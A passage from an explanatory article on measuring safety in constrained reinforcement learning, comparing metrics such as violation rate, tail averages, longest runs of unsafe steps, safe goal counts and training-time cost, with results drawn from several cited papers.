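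The third column is the per-episode violation rate for a limit of 20. The last column is a tail average, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR). F looks safer than the mixture by violation rate but much more dangerous by tail average. Reporting both is useful because the violation rate does not measure the size of each violation, and the tail average does not measure how common smaller violations are.

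These measures separated two of Singh and colleagues' agents that looked almost the same on average. One used a Lagrange multiplier, and the other was the agent described earlier, with a budget of one violation per episode. Their returns were 34.3 and 34.2, and they killed 1.6 and 1.7 harmless creatures per 1,000 steps. But the Lagrangian agent killed more than one creature in 1.3 per cent of its episodes, compared with 0.4 per cent for the other agent. In their worst tenth of episodes, the agents killed an average of 1.14 and 1.04 creatures respectively.

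The difference was much larger in a second task, where each unit of wood harvested beyond the first eight counted as a violation. The Lagrangian agent had more than one violation in 55 per cent of episodes and the budgeted agent in 10 per cent. In the worst tenth of episodes, the Lagrangian agent averaged 3.73 violations and the budgeted agent 1.14. But Singh and colleagues matched these two agents only on return, so the Lagrangian agent may simply have had more violations overall.

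Tail measures require a full count of violations. The game's achievement records register only the first kill of each type of creature, so Singh and colleagues detected every death separately. They also tested all agents in a version of the game where violations never end an episode. If an episode ended at its first violation, its count could only be 0 or 1, so the average would determine the whole distribution and a tail average would add no information.

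*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost of the worst half of test episodes as well as the overall average. In the PointGoal1 task, CPO had an overall average cost of 42.6, compared with 57.1 for SAC-Lagrangian, which applies a multiplier to the SAC learning algorithm. In the worst half, the order reversed, with CPO averaging 85.2 and SAC-Lagrangian 83.0. CPO's worst-half average is exactly twice its overall average, so the better half of its episodes had no cost. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each agent had only ten test episodes. The average of the worst tenth would depend on a single episode.

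### The longest run of unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same cost can differ in when the unsafe steps occur. A robot with 24 unsafe steps may have brushed the edges of 24 hazards or stayed inside one for 24 steps. Eckel and colleagues argue that the long stay is usually more harmful. They also think brief contact is more useful during training, because the agent learns where the boundary is.

Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), takes three steps to calculate:

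1. In each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. In each batch of episodes, keep the highest of these values.
3. Average the values over one third of training. The published results use only the worst tenth of batches in each third.

In a 1,000-step episode, one run of 24 unsafe steps gives 0.024, and 24 separate unsafe steps give 0.001.

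Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a simple task they designed where the agent gets more reward the closer it is to the centre of a forbidden zone. Circle2D episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. WCSAC in the table is similar to SAC-Lagrangian but constrains a tail average of cost.

| Task and method | Final cost | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third |
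|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D level 3, CPO | 8.28 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D level 3, WCSAC | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| PointCircle1, TRPO-Lagrangian | 74.73 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian | 182.4 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst episodes late in training contained much longer runs of unsafe steps. WCSAC still produced the safer final agent. In PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had shorter runs of unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian but about twice the cost rate, so a reader who saw only EMCC, which measures the length of these runs, would prefer the agent with more unsafe steps.

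The comparison in PointCircle1 is also unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian, which collected 20 episodes per batch while SAC-Lagrangian collected one. The highest of 20 values tends to exceed a single value. If one episode in 50 is unsafe throughout and the others are perfectly safe, the worst tenth of batches averages 0.2 with one episode per batch. With 20 per batch, about a third of batches contain an unsafe episode, so the worst tenth averages 1. The Circle2D result is more convincing, because CPO had the lower values even though it collected ten episodes per batch and WCSAC collected one.

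A low EMCC can also mean that the agent has settled on an unsafe policy. At level 2 of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds of training, 0.18. Its agent was driving straight through the forbidden zone and spending 9 of the 50 steps there, above the limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where a steady cost above the limit reveals this behavior.

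### Counting safe goals

Separate averages also don't show whether high return and low cost occur in the same episodes. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in half of its episodes, always with a cost of 10, and stands still in the other half, with a cost of 0. Its success rate is 50 per cent and its average cost of 5 meets a limit of 5, but it never reaches the goal in an episode whose cost is within that limit.

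*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, from July 2026, reports a safe goal count that includes only goals reached within the limit, so this robot's count would be zero. The limit in the experiments was 5, so a safe goal could still include up to five unsafe steps. The paper also reports the safe goal rate, which is how quickly the count rises, and the total number of goals reached.

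The researchers tested their own method, SafeDSR, in mazes with one, two or three rooms. In the one-room maze, the two PID Lagrangian methods ended with safe goal rates above 80 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for SafeDSR. SafeDSR was the only method to exceed 60 per cent with two rooms and 30 per cent with three. However, they tuned SafeDSR for these mazes and ran most of the other methods with default settings.

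A safe goal count is easy to understand, but as a single score it can hide how often an agent breaks the limit. An agent that reaches the goal safely in 60 per cent of episodes and breaks the limit in the rest ranks above one that reaches it safely in 55 per cent and stands still in the rest. The count also favours faster agents, because episodes end at the goal and training has a fixed number of steps. In 500,000 steps, an agent with a 50-step route can complete 10,000 episodes, while one that takes a safer 100-step route can complete only 5,000. Reporting safe goals as a share of episodes avoids this second problem, and adding the violation rate would distinguish the unsafe agent from the idle one.

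### Comparing agents with equal return

Another approach is to compare safety only between agents with similar returns. Lim, Jeong and Lee (April 2026) did this in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* for CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They recorded the return and the largest pole angle every 100 episodes during training, grouped these checkpoints by return, and compared each method's average largest angle within each group.

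Their method, which learns from a behavior policy designed to avoid unsafe states, had smaller angles than the alternatives at most levels of return, and they report that it had the smallest angle at the maximum return of 500. They also found that the comparison could mislead, because a method called CQL had small angles in several settings but performed poorly overall. Equal-return comparisons should therefore include each method's final return, as well as the number of checkpoints in each group, since some groups had none for some methods.

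CartPole is also an easy case for this comparison. An episode ends when the pole tips too far, so keeping the pole upright improves both return and safety. Lim and colleagues found that angles fell as returns rose for every method. Among the five robots, more return always comes with more cost. An equal-return comparison would be more informative there, because it would show whether one method can achieve the same return at a lower cost.

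### Cost during training

The final cost and all the measures of test episodes describe a finished agent. The cost rate describes the harm done while the agent was learning, and the final cost is a poor guide to it. In Eckel and colleagues' Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, two methods finished within the cost limit of 25:

| Method | Return | Final cost | Cost rate | Unsafe steps in 10 million |
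|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 868 | 15.1 | 0.17 | 1.7 million |
| CPO | 531 | 18.7 | 0.12 | 1.2 million |

TRPO-Lagrangian did better than CPO on both return and final cost, but it took about half a million more unsafe steps during training. Whether those steps outweigh the extra return depends on whether the robot learns among people or in a simulator. Adding the cost rate to the final cost would hide this difference, so the cost rate needs its own column.

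An offline agent doesn't explore during training, so its cost rate is zero, although collecting its data may have incurred a lot of cost. For other agents, readers also need the number of training steps, because an algorithm with half the cost rate of another causes five times as much harm if it trains for ten times as many steps.
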